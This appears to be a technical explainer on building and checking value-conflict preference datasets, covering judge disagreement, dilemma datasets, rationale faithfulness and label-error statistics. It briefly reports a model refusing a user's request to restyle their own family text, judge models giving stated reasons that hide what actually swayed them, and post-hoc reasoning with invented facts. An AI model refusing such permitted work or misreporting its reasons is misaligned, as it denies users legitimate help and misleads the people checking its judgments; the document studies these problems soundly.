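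At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 questions, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an internet company that could charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price on grounds of fairness, and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

Disagreement is evidence that a question is hard, but it doesn't show that two values conflict. The scales could also help check for conflict, because if one answer scores 5 or 6 for both values, the question did not force a choice. Models can also agree when values do conflict. Under OpenAI's specification, models should be factually accurate but should also present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. All five OpenAI models resolved that conflict in the same way when they refused to write an essay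 arguing that vaccines do more harm than good.

The team also checked whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with that specification. Three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole document and rated each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, with the majority rating taken as final. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, 1.1% received no clearly compliant answer from any of the five models. Among questions that divided the OpenAI models, the share rose to 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps to locate contradictions and unclear wording in the specification. The increase supports this conclusion, but at least one model gave a clearly compliant answer to about 95% of the divisive questions, so most of the disagreement arose where the specification allowed an acceptable answer.

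The judges often disagreed about compliance too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, or 72% on average, but some agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement for three or more raters, allows for this. The judges flagged 40% of answers on average, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, and kappa is

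$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

On this scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the rules, not carelessness. In one case, a user asked the assistant to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini rated the refusal compliant because the specification lets an assistant push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude rated it non-compliant because the specification also lets users transform their own text.

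No judge was consistently the strictest. Claude objected to a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and o3 allowed it. Claude did not object to the lack of a disclaimer in an answer about how banks assess loans, but o3 did. They disagreed despite having a long written standard, and a judge that has to pick the better of two answers to a dilemma often has only a sentence or two of guidance.

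Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 3,307 values come from Claude's traffic, so the list is skewed towards values that Claude tends to express. They also note that Claude models did most of the judging, and that differences between models may result from pretraining data or training methods as well as from gaps in a specification. They suggest adding human feedback on the scenarios in future work.

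Another weakness of the scoring prompt is that it printed each model's name above its answer. Chae and colleagues found that such labels can change a judge's scores even when they are false. Placing an answer on a scale may leave less room for favouritism than choosing a winner, but the prompt could easily have omitted the names.

### DailyDilemmas, CLASH and the Value Conflict Dilemma set

The stress test produced questions and scores, but no chosen or rejected responses. Three smaller datasets include fixed actions and labels. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains dilemmas from everyday life written by GPT-4. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) contains high-stakes dilemmas collected from medicine, business, journalism and government. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the Value Conflict Dilemma set (VCD), which was generated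 around four pairs of opposed preferences, such as risk-taking versus risk-averse.

| | DailyDilemmas | CLASH | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,360 dilemmas, 301 values | 345 dilemmas, 3,795 character perspectives | 4,652 items |
| Who wrote the scenarios | GPT-4 | People | GPT-4o |
| What the labels record | The values behind each of two actions | Whether a described character would accept the action | Which of two preferences each option expresses |
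| Human check | The researchers compared 90 dilemmas with Reddit posts | Students answered without seeing the intended labels | Annotators reviewed 200 scenarios with the labels in view |

To find real conflicts, Chiu and colleagues started with short descriptions of actions, such as eating food you don't like, from an existing collection of social norms. They chose actions on which people were expected to disagree at least somewhat. GPT-4 turned each description into a three-sentence dilemma ending in a yes-or-no question, described a bad outcome for each answer, then listed the people affected and the values at stake for each. The team generated over 50,000 dilemmas, dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, and sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics.

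In the dataset's main example, a friend has cooked you a dish you dislike. GPT-4 wrote a story in which eating it gives you food poisoning, so the values listed for eating include the "professionalism" of the health workers who treat you. The friend's "effort" is listed for both eating and not eating, so it doesn't distinguish the two choices. Both faults arise because GPT-4 drew the values from a story about the consequences, when the label is supposed to describe the action.

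Even sensible lists of values are difficult to interpret. In a dilemma about whether to disclose an illness, one option carries honesty, courage, love and three other values, and the other carries privacy, independence and self. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, point out that a model's choice to disclose may reflect only one of those six values. They used a rating system for team games, which estimates individual players' skill from their teams' results. Each value is treated as a player and each option as a team, so a value's rating rises when the options that carry it are chosen. With enough dilemmas, this can separate the influence of values that appear together in a single option.

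Nair and Wang also asked models to write long arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with the most important considerations. The preferences in these long answers correlated only weakly with those implied by the short choices. Labels on two-way choices may therefore be a poor guide to the preferences expressed in full replies, which make up most preference data.

The human check on DailyDilemmas tested realism. Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts, used text similarity to find the three closest dilemmas for each, and judged half of the resulting 90 dilemmas similar to their posts. Agreement between the two raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.526. This shows that many real conflicts have a counterpart in the dataset, but it is weaker evidence that a typical dilemma is realistic, because the 90 were the closest matches. The team did not have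 people check the value labels item by item. In a small word-level comparison, about 60% of the values for five well-matched posts also appeared in readers' comments. The dataset doesn't label either action in a dilemma as right.

Lee and colleagues avoided the problem of unrealistic dilemmas by taking theirs from websites. The dilemmas average about 520 words. GPT-4o identified the difficult action in each one and drafted a reason for it and a reason against it, which student inspectors corrected. GPT-4o then described 11 characters per dilemma, and inspectors revised the descriptions. Some characters hold firmly to one reason, some weigh both but lean one way, some change their minds, and some give both equal weight. The label records whether the character would find the action acceptable, and is "Ambiguous" for characters who give both reasons equal weight.

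Three students who had not worked on the characters then answered the same questions without knowing the intended answers. Mean kappa between the inspectors and the students was 0.985. That is very high for a dataset about moral dilemmas, but the students were judging what the person in a description would think, rather than giving their own moral views. An inspector had already edited each description to fit its label.

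CLASH also suggests a risk in letting models label dilemmas. GPT-4o answered correctly 93% of the time when a character leaned one way, but only 38% of the time when the character was evenly torn. The best of the ten models reached 63% on the evenly torn cases. These are older models, but a model judge with the same weakness would label an evenly balanced item as a confident preference.

GPT-4o wrote the VCD questions from a template that required realistic questions with two to five options, each attractive in its own way, and prohibited naming the preferences. GPT-4o also tagged each option with the preference it expressed. Human annotators confirmed 98.29% of the tags, and Wang and colleagues report 97.23% agreement among the annotators. The annotators could see each tag before judging it, which makes it easy to accept a doubtful tag. Students in the CLASH check had to produce the answer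 themselves, so their kappa of 0.985 is stronger evidence than the 98.29% for VCD.

### Extracting value subsets from existing data

Developers can also label the values in existing preference pairs. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) combined four datasets, including UltraFeedback, and used a small Mistral model to list the values in every response. They picked 15 values and made a training set for each. For example, a pair went into the honesty set if the model found honesty in exactly one of the two responses. If that was the rejected response, the team swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that training always rewarded the target value.

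Of the 31,483 pairs in the honesty set, 17,197 were swapped because only the rejected response showed honesty. A swapped pair might contain a real conflict, in which the original judge put something else above honesty, or it might contain an honest answer that was wrong or badly written. In the second case, training after the swap rewards those faults too. The method only identifies values, so someone still has to read the pairs to find the conflicts. The number of pairs per value also varies widely, from 66,509 for empathy to 637 for violence.

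For human evaluation, Arora and colleagues drew 100 examples from each set and had three people annotate each one. The annotators saw the response with four values, the target and three distractors, and could tick any number of them. At least one annotator ticked the target value in 76.67% of examples on average. The figure was 99% for violence and 84% for honesty, but only 54% for curiosity and 38% for empathy. The team suggests that people expect an assistant to be empathetic and notice empathy only when a response shows more of it than usual.

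That average is generous because it counts a value even if only one of the three annotators saw it. In 46% of examples, the three annotators ticked no value in common. They also checked only the response meant to show the value. A useful training pair needs the other response to lack it, and the precision figures don't measure that.

The team then used DPO to train eight open models on each set and counted how often their replies expressed the target value. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the average rose only from 2.8% to 4.5%. Requesting the value in a system prompt raised the average to 42.9%, and combining the prompt with training raised it to 48.8%. Untuned base models gained more from training alone, with Llama rising from 1.4% to 8.8%.

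Models trained and prompted for one value also changed in other ways. The justice models talked about fairness, the creativity models refused fewer harmful requests than the violence models, and the models for all 15 values became more validating towards users. Because these tests combined the prompt with training, they can't show how much the value labels contributed, but they suggest that training on a set labelled "creativity" may change more than creativity.

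### A real conflict, the value served and the winner

A label on a dilemma may mean that the values conflict, that an action serves a particular value, or that one action should be chosen. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Annotators who confirmed the tags in VCD agreed, for example, that an option was risk-averse, but they could agree on that without thinking the option was better or the choice was difficult.

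A developer can test whether a conflict is real by trying to write a response that satisfies both values. Which value an action serves is a descriptive question that readers can check, though they will agree more about violence than about empathy. Neither check determines which action should be preferred. People can agree on every fact and still rank the values differently, so this kind of disagreement among annotators need not be an error. Whoever builds the dataset has to make a policy choice about which action to prefer.

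Some datasets let users see that the verdict on a scenario depends on the ethical approach used to judge it. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) gives a scenario a separate right-or-wrong label for each of six approaches, including utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. Many of these labels are predictions from a trained classifier, which fills in those missing from the source datasets.

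Each training example in VCD states a user's preference, and the correct option is whichever one fits it, so the same scenario can appear with opposite answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on only one side of each pair, its accuracy for that side rose from 48% to 85%, but its accuracy for the opposite side fell from 64% to 35%. Training on both sides gave accuracies of 88% and 82%, respectively. Training that always favours the same side can therefore make a model worse at serving people who want the other, even when they say so.

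The record about Daniel is only partly right to set loyalty and helpfulness against honesty and the safety of the trainees. The exact letter the user wants would be dishonest, because the line about junior staff is misleading, but loyalty doesn't require that line. A letter that confirms Daniel's post and dates deceives nobody and does him little harm. It also does nothing to protect the trainees, so a letter can be honest without serving safety, although the record puts the two on the same side.

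A harder item would make both letters honest:

| | Letter with post and dates only | Letter that mentions the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Values served | Loyalty to Daniel, his privacy | Safety of the trainees, openness with the new firm |
| Cost | The firm learns nothing about the complaint | Daniel may lose the job over conduct already dealt with |
| Should it win? | If the policy puts the user's relationships first | If the policy puts third parties at risk first |

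Readers can check the first two rows. They can also look for a letter that warns the firm without hurting Daniel's chances, and if they find one, the conflict isn't real. The last row is different because the California ruling leaves employers free to write either letter, so the law doesn't settle the choice. The chosen response in the original record mostly avoids the decision by offering the user both letters, much as the assistant in Anthropic's power-grid transcript leaves the decision to the people who run the grid.

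Basic DPO gives the label on such a close decision the same weight as any other, but a dataset can at least record the policy used to choose it. Another developer who ranks the values differently could then swap the preferred and rejected responses and keep the rest of the item.

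## How rationales are written and checked

A dataset can record the policy behind each label, but a model usually has to write the rationale explaining how that policy applies to the two responses. The model can write the rationale before or after it knows the label, and a reader can conclude less from one written afterwards.

### Four ways to write a rationale

The cheapest way to produce a rationale is to show a model the prompt, both responses and the label, and ask why the chosen response is better. Just and colleagues generated their rationales this way. The model has to defend the label even if it is wrong, so nothing ensures that the rationale describes the real difference between the responses. For a question about which organs secrete hormones that keep the body in balance, Mistral-7B gave two rationales for the same label that cannot both be true. Asked for a general rationale,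 it wrote that the chosen answer simply named the kidneys and that the rejected one went into "excessive detail". Asked for a detailed rationale, it praised the chosen answer for naming the hormones and criticized the rejected one for naming none.

The running example works the same way. Suppose a labelling error had marked the misleading letter about Daniel as the chosen response. The table gives an invented rationale for each label.

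| Label | Rationale |
|---|---|
| The honest reply is better | "The new firm will put trainees under Daniel, and the line about junior staff would mislead it about exactly that. This response drops the line, explains why, and still gives the user a letter to send." |
| The misleading letter is better | "The user asked for a warm letter and this response supplies one, ready to send. HR has already ruled on the complaint, and the user, who knows Daniel, thinks he has learned from it. The other response drafts a letter that only confirms his post and dates, which will do little for a man with a family." |

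The second rationale is factually accurate, but it doesn't mention that the letter calls Daniel an outstanding mentor even though HR upheld a complaint that he harassed a trainee. Someone checking thousands of items could easily miss this omission.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports that rationales written with the label in view were similar in meaning to explanations the same models wrote independently. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only items the models had judged correctly, so it can't show what they write when the label is wrong.

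A tempting fix is to tell the model not to reveal the answer while it reasons. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this on user requests with known responses. For each token of the reasoning $R$, they measured how much seeing the answer $A$ reduced the model's uncertainty about what to write next:

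$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_t \big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and $Q$ is the request. The instruction reduced the number of words from the answer in the reasoning, but it increased $\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}}$. The team attributes this increase to the model having to keep track of an answer to avoid it. Both measures fell when the model first wrote an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", and then filled it in.

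The second way is to have the judge model reason before choosing. The reasoning can then influence the verdict, but it may not. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple probe could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had found could change the answer. When this made the model answer wrongly, its reasoning sometimes included invented facts or reached a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

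The third way is to critique both responses before comparing them. If a model critiques each response separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, it may list faults that both share. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge writes a short note on each text for each criterion, citing passages as evidence. It can't edit these notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and ranking on them alone. However, the notes cover only the listed criteria. In this paper those were accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, so a judge using them on the letters about Daniel might never consider the trainees.

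The fourth way is to rewrite a draft using written principles, as Bai and colleagues did for Constitutional AI. Anthropic's later experiments on training with reasons also include a rewriting step. The draft and its revision can form a pair, with the critique that prompted the revision as the rationale. This gives the best assurance of the four because the critique comes first and the model revises the draft to try to address it. The model may still ignore the critique or make other changes, such as adding length, but comparing the two versions line by line would show both problems. The method can't produce a rationale for a label on two existing responses.

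### Whether the stated reason drove the choice

To test whether a judge reports the real reasons for its verdicts, researchers can add an irrelevant detail that changes them and check whether the judge mentions it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled one response in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points. Labels naming a human, an expert or a language model as the writer also shifted verdicts. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its justifications, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

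The prompt partly explains that silence. Its instructions were to consider correctness and clarity, and its output format put the choice before the reason. But rationales for many preference datasets are collected in much the same way, and in those datasets a rationale about clarity could accompany a label that the judge chose for another reason.

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges adjust their explanations to fit a label even when the label doesn't change their verdict. They showed judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program, with true labels, false labels or none. They then compared explanations in cases where a false label had not changed the verdict. They report that the labels substantially affected the judges' rationales, and that Proof-Before-Preference made both verdicts and explanations much more stable.

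### Keeping rationales that reach the right answer

In the usual method, a model reasons its way to an answer, and a filter keeps the rationale if the answer matches the known label. An early version called STaR also gives the model the correct label as a hint when it answers wrong and has it try again, so for the hardest items the model is in effect justifying a label it was given.

The filter admits bad reasoning because bad reasoning is sometimes followed by the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share $g$ of items, always answering those correctly, and guesses among $k$ options on the rest. The unsound share of the rationales that pass is

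$$\frac{(1-g)/k}{g + (1-g)/k}$$

With $g = 0.6$, 12% of the surviving rationales are unsound when there are five options, and 25% when there are two, as in a preference pair. Sampling several rationales per item and keeping any that succeed makes the problem worse on hard items, because at least one of eight guesses between two options is correct 99.6% of the time.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and human experts preferred response B, partly because response A exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The rationale from o3 identified that A broke the limit, while the one from o3-mini favored B for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". Of the experts' four reasons, o3 matched three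 and o3-mini matched none. A filter that checked only the models' choices would have kept both rationales.

A judge model can choose the right response but give reasons that do not match a reference rationale, and how often this happens depends heavily on the model. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on HelpSteer3. The reasons did not match in 5.6% of correct verdicts for Gemini 3 Pro, 15.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 37.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 59.0% for RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is probably too low, because the same model compiled the references from human comments and graded the matches. A sound reason missing from the reference would also have counted as a mismatch.

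Checking only the verdict can also make a judge's reasoning worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct verdicts, the share of human reasons it matched fell from 25.1% to 21.1%, and the share of its own reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reward also required a match with the human reasons, the judge matched 37.2% of them and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The best of 19 leading models matched only about 40%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would list the same reasons.

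### Testing a rationale with follow-up questions

Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, added a second test to the usual filter. It works on multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes 16 rationales for each question and uses each one to answer it.
2. Using the same rationale, the model then answers a follow-up question about every option: is this option correct?
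3. The team keeps a rationale if it led to the right main answer and to enough right follow-up answers.

The team fine-tuned models on the surviving rationales, then ran DPO on pairs in which the chosen rationale had done better on the main question or the follow-ups. The table shows accuracy on ReClor (logic questions from graduate entrance exams), ARC (school science) and CSQA (common sense).

| Training data | Llama 3 8B: ReClor | ARC | CSQA | Gemma 7B: ReClor | ARC | CSQA |
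|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that reached the right answer | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 66.9 | 83.4 | 80.0 |
| Only those that also passed the follow-ups | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 80.5 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 |
| Correct answers without rationales | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 84.4 |

The follow-up filter improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.7 points, even though it left less training data. It worked best when fairly lenient, allowing two wrong follow-up answers on ARC and CSQA and three on ReClor. But training on the correct answers alone beat the full method in four of the six comparisons, including by almost 12 points for Gemma on ReClor. The experiment is good evidence that the filter picks better rationales, but it gives much less support for training on rationales at all.

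Follow-up scores need careful interpretation because a rationale that clearly supports one wrong option out of five should still get three follow-ups right. It misleads the model only about that option and the correct one. On CSQA, about 60% of the rationales with a wrong main answer scored exactly three.

The test doesn't transfer directly to preference pairs, because with two responses, "Is A better?" and "Is B better?" are the same question. A builder could change the facts instead. If the complaint against Daniel had been about late expense claims, a model working from the first rationale in the table should penalize praise for his mentoring much less. The second rationale gives no reason to change the verdict, because it doesn't depend on what the complaint was about.

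### The CoS-E and ECQA study

Many of these problems were already visible when *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) examined two sets of explanations by crowd workers, CoS-E and its successor ECQA. Both explain the answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, but ECQA also explains why the other options are wrong.

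The team classified 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand and found that 88% added no background knowledge. Many just repeated the answer, and one explanation of why a person would like a large house read "This word is most relevant". In a comparison on 120 questions, annotators found useful background in 86% of ECQA explanations and 30% of CoS-E explanations. The ECQA explanations also gave away the answer more often. People who saw the options and the explanation, but not the question, picked the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% with CoS-E.

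The team then trained T5, a small language model, on the questions with and without explanations. They also trained T5 to write explanations and used those in place of the human ones. The table gives accuracy on ECQA when every training question had an explanation.

| Explanations in training | No explanation at test time | Human explanation at test time | Generated explanation at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
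| None | 57.0% | 55.0% | not reported |
| Human | 38.1% | 96.6% | not reported |
| Generated | not reported | 93.4% | 44.6% |

Training with explanations helped only when the model also received a human explanation during the test. Without one, it did far worse than a model trained without explanations. The 96.6% figure mostly reflects how often ECQA explanations contain the answer.

To rule out such leaks, the team looked at questions whose CoS-E explanations gave background without revealing the answer. Including explanations for 5% of the training questions raised accuracy on this group from 40.7% to 59.9%, which the paper reports as a 47% improvement. The group has only 59 questions, so the gain is about 11 more correct answers. The comparison model also received explanations at test time after training without any, which lowered its accuracy on the full test.

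Annotators found background knowledge less often in the generated explanations than in the human ones. Training on the generated explanations still worked nearly as well as training on human ones, as long as the model received human explanations at test time. T5 is very small by current standards, so its poor explanations don't show what a current model would write, but the warning about leaks still applies.

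Another fault in ECQA was that every explanation discussed the correct option first. A model trained on 5% of the explanations in their original order partly learned to pick whichever option came first. It scored 93.9%, but only 76.7% when the team shuffled the sentences in the test explanations.

### Checks a builder can run

Four checks catch different faults. The last column applies each to the second rationale about Daniel, which defends the wrong label.

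| Check | Detects | Misses | Rationale for the misleading letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the label from the rationale alone | Text that announces the winner without giving reasons | Persuasive reasons for a wrong label | Passes, since it gives reasons |
| Match the rationale to its item | Stock praise that would fit any pair | Specific reasons that are wrong or trivial | Passes, since it mentions Daniel and HR |
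| Look for features that the responses lack | Invented quotations, facts and faults | Omissions | Passes, since its facts are right |
| Have people rate it on a written rubric | Omissions and weak comparisons, if the rubric asks about them | Whether the reason drove the choice | Fails, if the rubric asks about omissions |

For the first check, the builder hides the responses, replaces phrases such as "the better response" with neutral names, and asks a reader which response won. Peng and colleagues' framework similarly measures the share of a model's surprisal at the answer that the reasoning removes. For a two-way label, a model that starts at 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the rationale raises the label's probability to 87%, the surprisal falls to 0.2 bits and the score is 0.8. A high score doesn't show that a rationale is empty, because good reasons also point to the winner, so a reader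 who guesses correctly should also say which reason led to the guess. The rationale is empty if the only clue is a statement of the verdict.

In the second check, a reader sees one rationale and several pairs and picks the pair it belongs to. A rationale such as "more detailed and better organised" would match many of them. A reader can find the right pair from a name or a copied phrase alone, so the builder should mask those first. Whether a rationale fits its own pair also matters for training, since Just and colleagues found that swapping rationales between items badly damaged the resulting model.

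The third check breaks the rationale into separate claims and looks for each one in the responses. It would have caught at least one of the two rationales about the kidneys. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, automate it and add two further scores, without needing a reference rationale:

- **Soundness** measures whether the responses support the claims and whether each inference follows.
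- **Coverage** measures how many of the important differences the rationale addresses. A model lists these differences without seeing the rationale or its verdict.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict, assuming the worst about any criterion that the rationale ignores.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of soundness, coverage and decision support. Suppose helpfulness to the user has a weight of 0.2, and honesty and the trainees' safety together have 0.8. The rationale for the misleading letter addresses only helpfulness, so its coverage is 0.2. Its soundness is 1. If it fully establishes that the letter is more helpful, its decision support is (1 + 0.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2. The overall score is then about 0.34, compared with 0.47 for a simple average, so perfect soundness can't make up for the omissions. The weak point is the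 list of differences, because if the model that writes it also leaves out the trainees, the rationale will score well.

For the human rating, Wang and colleagues' list of seven flaws is a useful start. A reason is flawed if it:

- concerns only style;
- claims that a response is more correct without evidence;
- claims that it is more relevant without pointing to anything;
- praises one response without a comparison;
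- makes a claim that nobody could check;
- draws a conclusion that doesn't follow;
- contradicts another reason.

The rationale for the misleading letter arguably has none of these flaws, so the rubric needs another question, such as "Does the rationale leave out a difference that could reverse the verdict?" Raters should write down the main differences before they see the label or the rationale. Otherwise they may simply accept a fluent rationale, as annotators of the Value Conflict Dilemma set may have accepted doubtful tags.

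Even a rationale that passes all four checks may not give the real reason for the judge's choice. To test this, the builder can edit the feature the rationale cites and run the judge again. If the stated reason for rejecting the warm letter is the line about junior staff, the builder can delete that line and see whether the judge's preference for the honest reply weakens. If it doesn't, the line probably had little effect on the verdict.

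## Estimating label error from a human-checked sample

People can check only a small part of the labels and rationales in a large preference dataset. A developer therefore has them check a sample of the labels and uses the results to estimate how many of the others are wrong. The first calculations assume that the checkers never make mistakes, because this makes the arithmetic simplest.

### What ten errors in 200 items show

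Suppose a developer draws 200 pairs at random from a dataset of 10,000, and the checkers find ten wrong labels. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 200 pairs might have contained six errors or fifteen. A confidence interval gives the range of error rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. The Wilson interval calculates this range from the observed rate $\hat p$, the number of checked items $n$ and a constant $z$, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

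$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If checkers find ten errors in a sample of 200 labels, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the error rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, or about 270 to 900 wrong labels in a dataset of 10,000. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many checked labels.

| Errors found | Items checked | Estimate | 95% Wilson interval |
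|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 10 | 200 | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |

Many textbooks teach the simpler Wald interval, which omits the terms with $z^2$. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) strongly discourage using it because it performs poorly when the error rate is near zero, which is where developers hope it will be. If the checkers find no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, which would mean the dataset is certain to have no errors. Klie and colleagues prefer exact intervals, which tend to be slightly too wide. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared many methods in simulations with fewer than 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data.

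A dataset can contain label errors even if a checked sample has none. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels in a row is $(1-e)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is about 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With only 50 labels, all correct, the developer can rule out only rates above about 6%.

Few datasets come with an estimate of label error. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the surveyed publications that used human annotation reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6%, and the median checked sample was 200 items. If a dataset had a 6% error rate in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval would be 3.5% to 10.2%.

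A developer who only has to accept or reject a batch of labels can use acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. For example, the developer might check 150 items and accept the batch if no more than six are wrong. This plan accepts about 97% of batches with an error rate of 2% and fewer than 5% of batches with a rate of 8%. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees, but it doesn't give the developer an estimate to publish.

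### Random, stratified and filtered samples

These calculations require a random sample, in which every pair has the same chance of selection. The error rate among the first 200 pairs in the file, or the 200 that look most suspicious, can be very different from the rate in the whole dataset.

Stratified sampling divides the dataset into groups and draws a random sample from each. This ensures that the sample includes enough rare or difficult items, but the developer has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose the judge model was confident about 9,000 pairs and unsure about 1,000, and people check 100 from each group. They find two errors among the confident labels and 20 among the others, so 11% of the checked labels are wrong. Weighting by group size gives an estimated error rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% for the whole dataset.

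*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) gives an example of a targeted check. The team used a language model to label responses for risk factors for psychological harm, most of which were rare. They oversampled the rare cases, and one annotator gave 2,959 yes-or-no labels on 644 responses. The model's labels matched 92.4% of the annotator's, but the team cautions that this figure describes the targeted sample, not the overall accuracy of the labels.

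A check made after filtering measures label error only in the pairs that were kept. Suppose a filter removes 2,500 of 10,000 pairs, and people find that 2% of the remaining labels are wrong. That is about 150 errors, but the removed pairs could have contained anywhere from none to 2,500 more, so the judge's original error rate could have been anything from 1.5% to 26.5%. The check also can't show whether the filter removed bad labels or just the hardest dilemmas. To find out, the developer needs to check a sample of the discarded pairs too.

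### Agreement beyond chance

When no one knows the correct labels, researchers measure agreement between raters instead, usually with a correction for chance. For two raters, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares that the first and second raters put in class $k$.

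The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items. If both divide their labels evenly between two classes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. If both put 85% of items in one class, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, and kappa is 0.105/0.255, or about 0.41.

For preference pairs, kappa depends on how the researcher codes the labels. Suppose both raters prefer the more honest response 85% of the time, and that response appears first in a random half of the pairs. Coding their choices as "first" or "second" gives a kappa of about 0.70, while coding the same choices as "honest" or "loyal" gives a lower one. A paper that reports kappa should therefore also report the raw agreement and the share of labels in each class.

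For Fleiss's kappa, $p_o$ is the average share of rater pairs that agree on an item, and $p_e$ is the sum of the squares of each class's overall share of the ratings. Different people can rate different items, but every item needs the same number of ratings. Fleiss's kappa was 0.42 among the judges of compliance with OpenAI's specification.

Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing ratings and treats some disagreements as worse than others:

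$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole dataset. On a scale such as HelpSteer3's, the researcher can set a small distance between "better" and "much better" and a large one between ratings that favour different responses.

### When the checkers make mistakes

Agreement is not accuracy, because annotators make mistakes as well. Suppose 95% of the labels are right, annotators are right on 90% of items, and their errors are independent of the errors in the labels. On a two-way choice, the annotator and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

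$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

A developer who treated the annotators as infallible would estimate a label error rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%. About two thirds of the disagreements would be the annotators' mistakes. Changing every disputed label to match the annotator's would therefore raise the error rate among the checked items from 5% to 10%.

If the developer knows the annotators' accuracy $h$ and the agreement rate $g$, the accuracy of the labels is

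$$a = \frac{g + h - 1}{2h - 1}$$

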